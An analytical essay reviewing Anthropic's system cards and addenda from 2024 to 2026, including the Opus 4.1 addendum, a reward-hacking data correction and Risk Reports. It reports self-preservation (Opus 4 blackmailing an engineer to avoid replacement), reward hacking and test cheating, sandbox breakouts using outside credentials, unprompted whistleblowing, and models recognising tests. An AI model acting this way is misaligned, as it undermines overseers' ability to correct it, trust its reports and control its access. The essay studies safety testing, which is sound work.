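The addendum covers Haiku's catastrophic risks in much less detail than Sonnet's. Anthropic wrote that both models had been tested for biological, hacking and autonomy risks, but it described only the tests of the upgraded Sonnet, and its finding that ASL-3 safeguards were unnecessary was also about that model. Readers have to infer that the finding applies to Haiku. This is reasonable because Haiku was the weaker model, scoring 41.6% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 65.0% for the upgraded Sonnet, and 40.6% on SWE-bench Verified,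 compared with 49.0%. Still, Haiku beat the June Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, so its small size alone was not enough to dismiss the risk.

Human ratings of Haiku's behavior were less reassuring. Anthropic asked raters to compare each model with the June Sonnet, which counts as 50%. For harmlessness, the new Haiku scored 43%, the lowest of the six models compared, while the older Claude 3 Haiku scored 49%. Anthropic did not comment on this result either, though it reported that its red team had found less harm from the new Haiku than from the old one.

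Claude 3.5 Haiku could process only text at launch, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for omitting image results. The model still could not read images when it later reached the Claude apps, so the app passed them to Claude 3 Haiku, according to Data Phoenix's *Claude 3.5 Haiku is now generally available*. Willison updated his post to note that Claude 3.5 Haiku had gained image support on February 25, 2025. Customers were using the feature by April 10, when Anthropic reported a fault with it in *Issues when using Claude 3.5 Haiku with vision* (2025).

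Anthropic does not appear to have published image test results for Haiku when it added image input in February, or afterward. It may have run tests without publishing them, since its red-teaming for the October release included images. The addendum left out image results for Haiku because the model could not yet accept images, but that reason no longer applied after February. Images give users another way to make harmful requests. A short update with the standard image benchmarks and the image safety test from the Claude 3 card would have filled the gap.

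### Two models with one name

After October 22, "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could mean either of two models. The 96.4% refusal rate on toxic prompts and the 33.4% score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, applied only to the June snapshot. A company that had approved the model based on the June addendum could have staff using a model with different refusal behavior under the same name.

Developers could tell the two models apart by their identifiers in Anthropic's API, which ended in 20240620 and 20241022. People rarely use these identifiers in conversation or on charts, so they invented labels. The institutes wrote "Sonnet 3.5 (old)" and "Sonnet 3.5 (new)", METR used similar labels, and some users called the October model Claude 3.6. Anthropic marked the upgraded model as "(New)" in the addendum's tables. These labels work only until the next upgrade. Two days after the launch, Barnes interrupted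 her talk to ask Anthropic to "please fix your naming schemes", because the shared name had made her graphs confusing to label.

US AISI and UK AISI gave the wrong release date, October 10, in one passage of their technical report, although they gave the correct date in the introduction and in the model's identifier.

Published scores can differ even for the same snapshot. AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in a public catalog of AI agents, lists 53% on SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic had reported 49.0%. The higher score may come from running the model with different software, which Anthropic had expected to improve the result. Anyone comparing two Claude releases therefore needs to know the test setup as well as the snapshot.

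## February to August 2025: full cards, then an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its own full system card, although its version number was only 0.2 higher than its predecessor's. Anthropic's *Claude 3 model card*, a page of its developer documentation, listed a "Claude 3.7 system card" beside the older Claude 3 card, which it described as having "an addendum for 3.5".

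Claude 3.7 Sonnet's abilities justified the longer document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the earlier model had become more capable in every area of catastrophic risk. In trials, it had also given people some help on stand-ins for weapons tasks. For the first time, Anthropic had run its risk tests on several snapshots during training instead of waiting for a finished model.

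### The Claude 4 card

Anthropic published the Claude 4 card in May 2025. Willison's *System Card* (2025) gives its length as 120 pages, nearly three times that of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. Much of the growth came from two new chapters, on alignment and model welfare, which fill about 52 of the 124 pages in the revised version.

In the alignment chapter, Anthropic looked for signs that Opus 4 had goals of its own, deceived people or would sabotage safeguards. It found little evidence of hidden goals or systematic deception, but some alarming behavior in extreme scenarios. In one, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as a more capable model with the same values. Anthropic had built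 the scenario so that the only alternative to blackmail was to accept being replaced.

Early snapshots behaved much worse than the released model. Given certain developer instructions, they would help plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful developer instructions. It restored the dataset and made several other changes. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, examined one early snapshot and advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Apollo did not repeat its tests on the final version. These snapshots all came from training a single model, so behavior can change a great deal between two versions with the same name.

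The welfare chapter covers whether Opus 4 has preferences or something like distress, in case these matter morally. For example, Anthropic let the model end conversations with 850 simulated users, and it did so most often when they asked for harmful content. Anthropic stressed that it was deeply uncertain what this behavior means.

Even this long card did not cover the two models equally. The alignment assessment targeted Opus 4, and Anthropic ran most of the alignment tests only on that model. Anthropic expected to make similar assessments for "future frontier-advancing models", which left open what it would do for an upgrade.

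### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

That spring, Google and OpenAI drew criticism for releasing models without this kind of document. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April. It said the release was experimental and that it planned to publish a card once the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April and said it would not issue a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

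Google's reason is weaker than OpenAI's. A publicly available model carries the same risks whether or not its developer calls the release experimental, and Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model. OpenAI's reason resembles the frontier-only limit in the White House commitments of July 2023. It works reasonably well for catastrophic risk if stronger models have already passed the relevant tests, but it doesn't cover ordinary behavior, because a weaker model can still refuse too little, mislead its users or follow instructions hidden in a web page.

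Anthropic's argument for Opus 4.1 a few months later was closer to OpenAI's than to Google's, since it also relied on a comparison with a model that had already been tested. But Opus 4.1 was at Anthropic's frontier, and Anthropic published results for it on the day of release.

### The case for an addendum

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, with a launch post, *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), that linked to the addendum. There, Anthropic cited the RSP rule described earlier to justify the lighter treatment. It judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition for a comprehensive assessment.

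The time condition is easy to accept, because the comprehensive assessment of Opus 4 was less than three months old. Readers have to judge the effective compute condition from the results of the voluntary tests, which mostly look like those of Opus 4.

The launch post makes the upgrade look slightly larger than the addendum does. Anthropic reported a score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, the highest of any of its models, and recommended that customers switch from Opus 4 "for all uses". It also included a finding from Windsurf, a maker of coding software, that the gain over Opus 4 on Windsurf's junior developer benchmark was about as large as the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, which had received a full card. But one customer's coding benchmark is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic published the comparison itself. In the same post, it promised "substantially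 larger improvements" in the coming weeks, so it clearly regarded this release as small.

The Opus 4.1 addendum was clearly better than the 2024 addenda. Anthropic stated near the beginning which rule applied and why, and published scores for most of the risk tests. It still documented Opus 4.1 much less thoroughly than Opus 4.

| | Claude 4 card, May 2025 | Opus 4.1 addendum, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
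| Length | 120 pages | 22 pages |
| Refusal of harmful single requests | Several languages | English only |
| Ambiguous requests, long conversations, standard jailbreaks | Tested | No results |
| Prompt injection and malicious coding | Scores | "Similar" to Opus 4 |
| Automated behavioral audit | 414 transcripts of the final Opus 4 | 1,160 transcripts for each of three models |
| Weapons trials with people, expert probing | Yes | No |
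| AI research tests | Two suites and a staff survey | Part of one suite |
| Government testing before release | US and UK institutes | None |

### Refusals and misuse

Anthropic described its tests of ordinary misuse as an "abridged version" of the usual set. On single requests that clearly broke Anthropic's rules, Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response 98.76% of the time, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. The difference is larger than the margins of error. Both models rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics (0.08% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Opus 4).

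Opus 4 had scored higher in the May card, at 98.43%, but Anthropic had since added policy areas, replaced some of the prompts and dropped languages other than English. Because the test had changed, comparing Opus 4's May score with Opus 4.1's August score would misleadingly show an improvement of only a third of a percentage point. Anthropic made the August comparison fair by testing Opus 4 again on the new set.

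The restriction to English matters because a model that refuses a request in English may comply in another language. Anthropic also published no new results for ambiguous requests, long conversations or StrongREJECT, a benchmark of common jailbreaks. Customers had good reason to want the StrongREJECT figure for Opus 4.1, because in the May results at least one jailbreak had worked on 18.21% of the prompts for Opus 4 in its standard mode, compared with 6.71% for Sonnet 4.

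Anthropic reported only that Opus 4.1 was similar or comparable to Opus 4 on child safety, political bias, misuse of computer use, malicious coding and prompt injection. For the first three, readers lost nothing by getting an addendum instead of a full card, because the May card also gave no figures and only described how Opus 4 compared with earlier models.

For prompt injection and malicious coding, the addendum gives no new scores and says only that Opus 4.1's results were "very similar" to Opus 4's. In May, Anthropic had tested Opus 4 on about 600 prompt-injection scenarios and reported a prevention score of 71% without extra safeguards and 89% with them, along with a safety score of 88% on malicious coding. "Very similar" could cover differences that matter to a customer. Sonnet 4 had scored 86% on prompt injection with safeguards, which many people would call very similar to 89%. But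 if these scores are the share of attacks stopped, the lower one means 14 successful attacks out of 100 instead of 11. Anthropic must have had the new scores to make the comparison, and could have printed them in two lines.

Anthropic did publish numbers for discriminatory bias. It used a standard set of questions about people of different ages, genders and other groups. When a question contained enough information to answer it, Opus 4.1 was right 90.7% of the time and Opus 4 91.1%. When it didn't contain enough, both models correctly declined to guess 99.8% of the time. The addendum includes no equivalent of the open-ended test from May, in which Anthropic varied a person's race, religion or gender in requests about jobs, health care and money.

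### The behavioral audit

Anthropic ran only what it called a lightweight follow-up on Opus 4.1's behavior, aimed at finding large unexpected changes. The main part was an automated audit. Anthropic wrote 290 short instructions for scenarios, such as asking the model to help acquire nuclear weapons or giving it a chance to change its own safeguards. A second AI model, based on Opus 4, acted out these scenarios with each model tested, in conversations of 24 to 64 turns. This produced four transcripts per scenario for each of Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, or 1,160 per model.

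A model then scored every transcript from 1 to 10 on eight traits, including deception of the user, unexpected initiative, self-preservation and cooperation with misuse. The clearest change was in cooperation with extreme misuse, where the share of transcripts scoring above 5 fell by about 25% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. Anthropic warned readers not to rely on the absolute scores because they depend heavily on the chosen scenarios. The result therefore shows that Opus 4.1 is safer than Opus 4 in such situations, but not how often either model would help a real criminal.

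This improvement shows the value of testing. Anthropic had expected the two models to behave almost identically, but one important behavior still changed by a quarter. If the company had carried over its conclusions about Opus 4, it would have missed this change and would also have missed an equally large one for the worse.

Other traits changed less. Anthropic saw slightly more signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and called this concerning because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Whistleblowing and self-preservation occurred in the most extreme scenarios at about the same rates as before.

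The August audit was larger than the one in the May card, but it was almost the whole assessment. In May, Anthropic had also checked whether Opus 4 hid its abilities during tests, whether its written reasoning matched what it did, and whether it could carry out sabotage unnoticed. Staff had spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from several snapshots of the model. In August, Anthropic reported only that it had read a selection of transcripts and found no clear qualitative difference. The auditor was built on Opus 4, so it may overlook the same things as the closely related Opus 4.1.

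Anthropic tested for blackmail separately, with a scenario similar to the one in the Claude 4 card. It found no significant difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, both of which attempted blackmail at rates it called concerning. It ran this test on in-training models instead of the released ones. If they were very late snapshots, the results probably hold for the released models too. But the Claude 4 card shows that models can change a lot during fine-tuning, and Anthropic did not explain in the addendum how the tested models differed from the released ones or why it had not repeated the test.

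The welfare assessment reused the same 1,160 transcripts. Anthropic applied four more scorers, for positive emotion, negative emotion, spiritual statements and behavior that an AI judge considered admirable. It found no clear change in the first three. The judge rated many conversations as admirable, in part because the model had protected vulnerable people or resisted misuse constructively. But it sometimes also gave that rating when the model reported wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative, which Anthropic did not consider desirable. In May, the welfare chapter had included an outside evaluation, tests of which tasks the model preferred and long conversations between two copies of the model.

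### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means meeting the literal requirements of a task without doing what the person wanted. For instance, a model asked to write a program might make it print the exact answers that the tests check for. Anthropic measured reward hacking in six ways.

| Share of attempts with reward hacking | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting coding tasks, judged by a classifier | 9% | 12% |
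| Tempting coding tasks, judged by hidden tests | 13% | 14% |
| Impossible tasks, no special instructions | 51% | 52% |
| Impossible tasks, with instructions not to hack | 19% | 18% |
| First training environment | 15% | 10% |
| Second training environment | 2% | 3% |

Anthropic reported that the two models had the same average rate but that Opus 4.1 "may be somewhat more likely to hack in deployment settings". Both can be true because Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on four of the six measures in the table, but a five-point improvement in one training environment made up for most of this. Without the two training environments, which customers never encounter, the average is 24% for Opus 4.1 and 23% for Opus 4. The difference is very small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so it could be due to chance.

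Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing a possible decline that its average did not show. However, it did not repeat the warning in the launch post, where it recommended the upgrade for every use. Developers who let Claude write code with little supervision might have liked to see it there. Anthropic also made a small mistake in the addendum's caption, where it wrote that Sonnet 4 was the least prone to hacking "across all categories". In the first training environment, Opus 4.1 had a lower rate (10%) than Sonnet 4 (13%).

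### Catastrophic-risk tests

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 under the ASL-3 safeguards it already used for Opus 4, so it needed to establish only that the model did not call for ASL-4, the next level. ASL-4 concerns models that could substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources or, for autonomy, do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

This makes some of the omissions reasonable. The most expensive test in May was a trial in which small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only internet access scored 25% on average, and people who could also use Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and the point of significant additional risk at five times. It considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.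 Repeating the trial for Opus 4.1 would not have changed the decision, since the ASL-3 safeguards were already in place.

The evidence against ASL-4 in biology is thinner. In August it consisted of two automated tests, and Anthropic had pointed out weaknesses in both in May. One is a set of six computational biology tasks, such as analyzing and modifying pathogens with specialized software. On four of the six, every model scored below the level of concern, and Opus 4.1 improved slightly on two. But in May, Anthropic had found that models could do very well on some tasks by looking up published answers, and that on one task half of the Claude 4 outputs were above the lower limit.

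The other test is the "creative biology" questionnaire, on which Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 scored almost the same. In May, Anthropic had called it only a weak signal. It had no clear passing score, and Anthropic noted that comparing each model with the one before can hide when a series of small gains crosses a threshold. That warning applies to incremental releases generally, and especially to this addendum, whose main argument is that Opus 4.1 scored about the same as Opus 4.

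In May, Anthropic had relied on more than these two tests. A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity had spent two days trying to get help from Opus 4 with new kinds of biological weapons, and concluded that the model was unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree. Repeating this exercise with Opus 4.1 would have taken fairly little effort and would have addressed the question that still mattered. The specialist would probably have reached the same conclusion, since Opus 4.1 scored so close to Opus 4 on the other biology tests.

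Some of the published results in biology and autonomy follow, with the limits that Anthropic had set out in the May card.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring and designing a virus, first task | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.80 (for ASL-3) |
| Acquiring and designing a virus, second task | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.80 (for ASL-3) |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | More than 21 |
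| Improving a weaker model on a text-based task | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.99 times | 2.84 times | 4 times |
| Writing a compiler for a new language, basic tests passed | 64.4% | 74.4% | 90% |
| Writing a compiler for a new language, advanced tests passed | 9.4% | 6.8% | 90% |

Both models passed the limit on the first virus task, but that limit is for ASL-3, which already applied. Opus 4.1 came within three problems of the limit on the software test. Crossing that limit would not have required ASL-4 either, because Anthropic treats the test as a checkpoint by which it wants ASL-3 security to be in place or nearly in place. The research tests do bear on ASL-4, but Opus 4.1 did worse than Opus 4 on most of them.

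These results fit Anthropic's claim that the improvement was incremental, but they show how noisy the tests are. The score for improving a weaker model fell by about a third. Anthropic attributed the lower scores to normal fluctuation, which is plausible because several of them are the best of several attempts. But if chance can lower a score that much, it can also hide a real gain of similar size.

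The hacking results have the same problem. Anthropic tested 35 challenges from Cybench, a public collection of security puzzles, and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. Opus 4.1 solved two more than Opus 4, which solved 16. In May, Opus 4 had solved 22 out of 39. Even if those 22 included every challenge that Anthropic later dropped, it should still have solved at least 17 of the 35. Either chance or a change in the setup must have altered its score, so Opus 4.1's lead of two may not mean much. The RSP has no formal threshold for hacking, so no decision depended on this result.

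Anthropic also skipped its second suite of AI research tests and its staff survey. Opus 4 had been far below the limits on both: it scored 0.355 on the suite, where the limit was 0.6, and none of the four researchers surveyed thought it could replace a junior colleague. A small upgrade was very unlikely to close those gaps. In May, Anthropic had also tested versions of Opus 4 without safety training, because a model that refuses to answer can appear less capable than it is. Anthropic did not mention such versions of Opus 4.1, and this omission is harder to assess.

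### Outside testing

In the addendum's section on third-party assessments, Anthropic said it had not arranged new tests with governments before the release, because the improvements were incremental. It wrote that the outside assessments of Opus 4, described in the Claude 4 card, "remain relevant" for understanding Opus 4.1. It did not mention any new testing by private organizations.

A reader who follows this reference will learn little. The Claude 4 card names the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the UK AI Safety Institute) and lists the areas they tested, but it gives no findings. Anthropic therefore applied to Opus 4.1 a conclusion from testing whose results the public had never seen.

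It was also a step back from 2024, when government testers examined both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The decision is understandable for a model this close to its predecessor, because the institutes have limited staff and time. But without outside testers, the public had to rely on Anthropic for both the claim that Opus 4.1 was only a small step beyond Opus 4 and the tests supporting it.

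### The impossible-tasks correction

While preparing the addendum, Anthropic found an error concerning the impossible tasks in the Claude 4 card's reward-hacking table. In these tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, receives realistic programming requests that no honest solution can satisfy, for example because one of the tests contains a bug. The model can either admit this or cheat. Anthropic ran the tasks once with minimal instructions and once with an added request to write a general solution and report any problem with the task.

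Anthropic originally reported that the added request cut cheating by Opus 4 from 47% to 5%. The correct figures were 51% and 19%.

| Share of impossible tasks with cheating | Claude 4 card, May to September 2 | Addendum of August 5, and Claude 4 card from September 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, minimal instructions | 47% | 51% |
| Opus 4, told not to cheat | 5% | 19% |
| Sonnet 4, minimal instructions | 45% | 51% |
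| Sonnet 4, told not to cheat | 10% | 7% |

Anthropic said in a footnote to the addendum that the figures for minimal instructions had changed because it had since run more attempts, and that the figures with the added request had changed because of an error in the original number for Opus 4. It did not explain the error or why the number for Sonnet 4 had also changed.

The correction reversed Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 "may be more steerable" than Sonnet 4. The original figures had made Opus 4 look better at following an instruction not to cheat, but in the corrected figures it cheated almost three times as often as Sonnet 4 after that instruction. Anthropic had recommended the instruction to users, so a developer who relied on it with Opus 4 would have expected cheating on one impossible task in 20, when the real rate was nearly one in five.

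Opus 4.1's own rate with the added request was 18%. Because of the error, anyone who compared that with the 5% in the Claude 4 card would have thought the upgrade had made the model much worse, when almost nothing had changed.

Anthropic published the correct numbers on August 5 but left the wrong ones in the Claude 4 card until September 2. Until then, the correction appeared only in a footnote to the Claude Opus 4.1 addendum, where someone deciding between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had little reason to look. The addendum also referred readers to the Claude 4 card for background, so Anthropic was directing them to a table it knew was wrong. In the revised card's changelog, Anthropic acknowledged the earlier publication date but did not explain the delay.

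Anthropic also replaced the numbers in the table without updating the caption, which still describes Opus 4 as the best model on this test and the added request as reducing its cheating "by over 9×". In the new figures, the request reduces cheating by a factor of about 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4.

A headline claim in the same chapter is probably out of date too. Anthropic still reports that Opus 4 reduced reward hacking by an average of 67% compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Averaging the six original rates for each model gives a reduction of about 68%, but the corrected rates give about 61%.

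In another footnote to the addendum, Anthropic corrected two sets of scores from a test of whether models can design virus DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The September changelog does not list this correction. The revised card still contains an explanation of why the Claude 4 models scored lower on one of the two affected criteria, though Anthropic's own error may have caused that drop.

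## September 2025 to November 2026: full cards with lighter testing inside them

The Opus 4.1 addendum appears to be the last one Anthropic published. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got its own system card in September 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 in October and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic continued this practice when it began releasing models much faster. It documented at least eleven releases with system cards, about one every three weeks, between April 7, 2026, when it published the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and November 9, the date of *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

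The cards are long, but the amount of testing they describe varies. Anthropic tests a model less, especially for weapons risks, when it ranks the model below one it has already assessed.

### From addendum to full card

The closest thing to an exception is that Anthropic documents each pair of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos releases in one card. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and hacking and is open only to approved organizations. For version 5.1, Anthropic ran the catastrophic-risk tests on Mythos so that Fable's extra safeguards would not hide what the model could do. This was the cautious choice and has little downside for Fable's customers.

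Anthropic published more documentation for Mythos Preview, which it never opened to the general public, than for an ordinary release. Besides the card, it wrote a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) about the danger that the model itself would act against Anthropic's intentions.

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, is the best comparison for Opus 4.1. Each raised the Opus version number by 0.1, and Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as an upgrade to Opus 4.7.

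| | Opus 4.1 addendum, August 2025 | Opus 4.8 card, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 22 pages | More than 240 pages |
| Harmful requests in long conversations | No results | Tested |
| Prompt injection | "Similar" to Opus 4 | A benchmark, adaptive attacks and a one-week bug bounty |
| Mental health | No results | Suicide, self-harm and disordered eating |
| Model welfare | Four scorers applied to existing transcripts | 37-page chapter with interviews and preference tests |
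| Outside testing | None mentioned | Several testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs |
| Weapons tests with people | None | None listed |

Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection. Its product safeguards closed the gap in practice, but developers who run the model without them need to know about the decline. Customers might have missed it without the longer format, because a one-word comparison like the one in the 2025 addendum would have explained it poorly.

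The last row of the table shows which kinds of testing did not return. Anthropic says its general process draws on automated tests, trials that measure how much a model helps people, and probing by outside experts. The Opus 4.8 card reports biology results under two headings, both for automated tests.

### Risk Reports

Under version 3 of the RSP, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic now makes its main argument about catastrophic risk in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's models at the time and their safeguards. On catastrophic risk, the system card for a new model then only has to explain how that model changes the latest assessment, if it does.

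Under the rule cited in the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of a new model if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analyzed in public. The analysis can go into the system card instead of a new Risk Report. The experts who write it follow much the same internal process as for a Risk Report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

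This rule is stricter than the old one in one respect, because Anthropic must now publish the analysis itself. Before 2026, if a model's capabilities had improved enough, Anthropic had to test it comprehensively but only had to publish a summary. The new rule is also vaguer, since the old policy had numerical triggers and Anthropic gives no number for "significantly" in its explanation of the new one.

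The baseline has changed too. Under the old rule, small gains added up until they triggered another comprehensive assessment. Now each published analysis moves the baseline, and even a short one in a system card seems to count. Each model in a series of modest upgrades could therefore fall short of "significantly more capable", even if the last was far more capable than the first. The regular Risk Reports limit this, because Anthropic has to reassess all its models within six months anyway.

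This rule did not require Anthropic to analyze the risks of Opus 4.8, because Anthropic ranked the model below Mythos Preview. The 36-page chapter on those risks was voluntary under the RSP, as were the tests of Opus 4.1 the year before.

A report on all models at a given date raises the question of which models exist on that date. In the forum post *joanv's shortform*, joanv noted that Anthropic had made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its own staff on February 24, the day it released the new RSP and the first Risk Report. Joanv asked whether the report should have mentioned the model. The question is fair because a powerful model can do harm inside the company that built it, and the public learned about this one six weeks later. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on changes to coverage dates and on unreleased models. Much of its alignment argument is about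 Mythos 5 and a model it calls only "Model 2".

### The thresholds

Anthropic's recent cards refer to four kinds of catastrophic risk:

- CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It corresponds to the ability that called for ASL-3 safeguards under the earlier policy.
- CB-2 is a similar threshold for new kinds of weapons.
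- Autonomy threat model 1 covers models that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive systems, so that their misbehavior could make a later catastrophe more likely.
- Autonomy threat model 2 covers models that could replace whole teams of leading researchers, or make them far more productive, in areas such as weapons development and AI itself.

If a model already has the safeguards for a threshold, Anthropic may go into less detail on whether the model crossed it. This is sensible, since the answer would not change what the company does. It also means the card gives less evidence on CB-1 once the safeguards are standard, and readers can no longer tell from it how far past the threshold a model is.

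Anthropic reworded CB-2 between the Mythos Preview card and the Opus 4.8 card. The old version covered models that could significantly help, for example, a team with expert backing to build weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new version raises the bar for the model's contribution and lowers it for the damage. The model must be able to replace scarce experts, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world, and the weapon's consequences need only be comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic considers this a clarification and believes its earlier arguments would also work for the new wording. That is probably right for models that were weak at original research, but any finding Anthropic carries over from an older card now depends on this assumption too.

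### How a conclusion carries over

For a model below the frontier, Anthropic chooses a reference model that it has already assessed and shows on a selection of tests that the new model is no more capable. It then applies the earlier finding to the new model.

If the reference model cannot design a new weapon and the new model is no better at any of the necessary skills, the new model cannot design one either, and an expensive trial would add little. But if the reference model can help with a known weapon, a weaker model may or may not be able to. Anthropic usually assumes that it can and applies the CB-1 safeguards. If that assumption is wrong, the safeguards at worst inconvenience some biologists.

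In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the July 2026 card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described risk evaluations of Opus models as taking place in the "shadow" of Mythos. He found both steps of the reasoning sensible but objected to the tests used in the second. He called the autonomy tests "fully saturated", meaning models already score close to the maximum, and saw no sign that Anthropic was fixing this. Two models can get the same score on a saturated test even if one is much more capable, so the test cannot show that the new model is no better.

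The reasoning is also much weaker for behavior than for ability. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary for Haiku 5.5 that a less capable model can still pose alignment risk, and its own test results support this. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Sonnet 5.5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 5.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for the stronger Opus 5.5.

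Anthropic used a comparison of this kind for at least five models in 2026.

| New model | Compared with | Anthropic's finding on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Mythos Preview | Does not advance the frontier |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | Opus- and Mythos-class models | Does not advance the frontier |
| Opus 5 (July) | Fable 5 | Not more capable overall |
| Sonnet 5.5 (September) | Opus 5.5 | Less capable on most tests |
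| Haiku 5.5 (October) | Mainly Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | Less capable on most tests |

A carried-over finding can also go out of date when its source does. In the July card, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. In August, after disclosing incidents in cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate for its models to "low". The Risk Report covers all models, so Anthropic could make this change once instead of in every card. But someone who reads only the older cards, such as Sonnet 5's, will still find "very low".

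### Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic argued briefly that Opus 4.8 had not reached the threshold for research automation, because its abilities fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold. The card supports this with five worked examples of mistakes that a human researcher would be expected to avoid, such as making things up and skipping an easy check.

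Assessing misalignment risk took more than ranking the models by capability. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 moderately more capable than Opus 4.7 on the relevant tests, less capable than Mythos Preview, and about as well behaved as Opus 4.7. It concluded that the new model did not raise the risk beyond the level it had assessed for Mythos Preview. Anthropic did a good deal of new work for this assessment, and the alignment chapter runs to more than 70 pages. It includes an automated audit, a review of the training data, tests of whether the model hides its abilities, and studies of the model's internal workings.

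This comparison is problematic because Mythos Preview had restricted access and Opus 4.8 did not. Restricting access lowers a model's risk, whatever its abilities, because the model has fewer chances to do harm. If Anthropic carries a low-risk rating over from a restricted model to one that anyone can use, it credits the second model with a safeguard it doesn't have. Anthropic recognized at least part of this problem and added an analysis of whether the model could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments, two dangers that general release brings into scope.

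The biology comparison with Mythos Preview relied on automated tests, two of them for CB-2. One covered modeling and designing RNA sequences, and the other covered predicting whether the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy would package its contents properly. Such tests measure specific skills well, but they don't show whether a team of people could combine those skills into a weapon, which is closer to what the threshold is about.

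Any weakness in the assessment of Mythos Preview also carries over to Opus 4.8. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined how reliable that assessment was. Anthropic had argued that its tests would probably have caught coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. The post did not treat the quality of such assessments as critical yet, because models at this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the tests showed. That is reassuring about Opus 4.8, but it makes the low rating depend on the limits of the models' abilities, which were moving every few weeks.

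### Opus 5 and Fable 5

Two months later, the reference model was barely ahead. Anthropic combines many tests into a capability index, its own version of one by the research group Epoch AI. Mowshowitz reported index scores of 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5. He judged Opus 5 marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology and modestly weaker overall. It was clearly weaker at chaining many software exploits, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on hacking tasks.

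"Not more capable overall" is therefore a fair summary, but it averages skills that moved in different directions. For catastrophic risk, the important comparison is skill by skill. Mowshowitz asked why Fable needed stricter biology filters than Opus 5 if the two were so close. In his account, Anthropic answered that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. These are handicaps in a long project, though a determined user might be able to reduce them with better instructions.

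### Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5

Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out in September 2026, shortly after Opus 5.5. Anthropic found it less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. Opus 5.5 had reached neither CB-2 nor the threshold for research automation, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not either.

On the capability index, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. In his later review of the Mythos 5.2 card, Mowshowitz gave a rule of thumb, drawn from METR's work, that five points roughly double a model's chance of succeeding at a given task. By that rule, the 1.19-point gap makes Opus 5.5 about 18% more likely to succeed. The scores support Anthropic's statement that Sonnet is broadly similar to Opus at research, or weaker. Because the gap is small, the finding about Sonnet is only about as secure as the finding about Opus.

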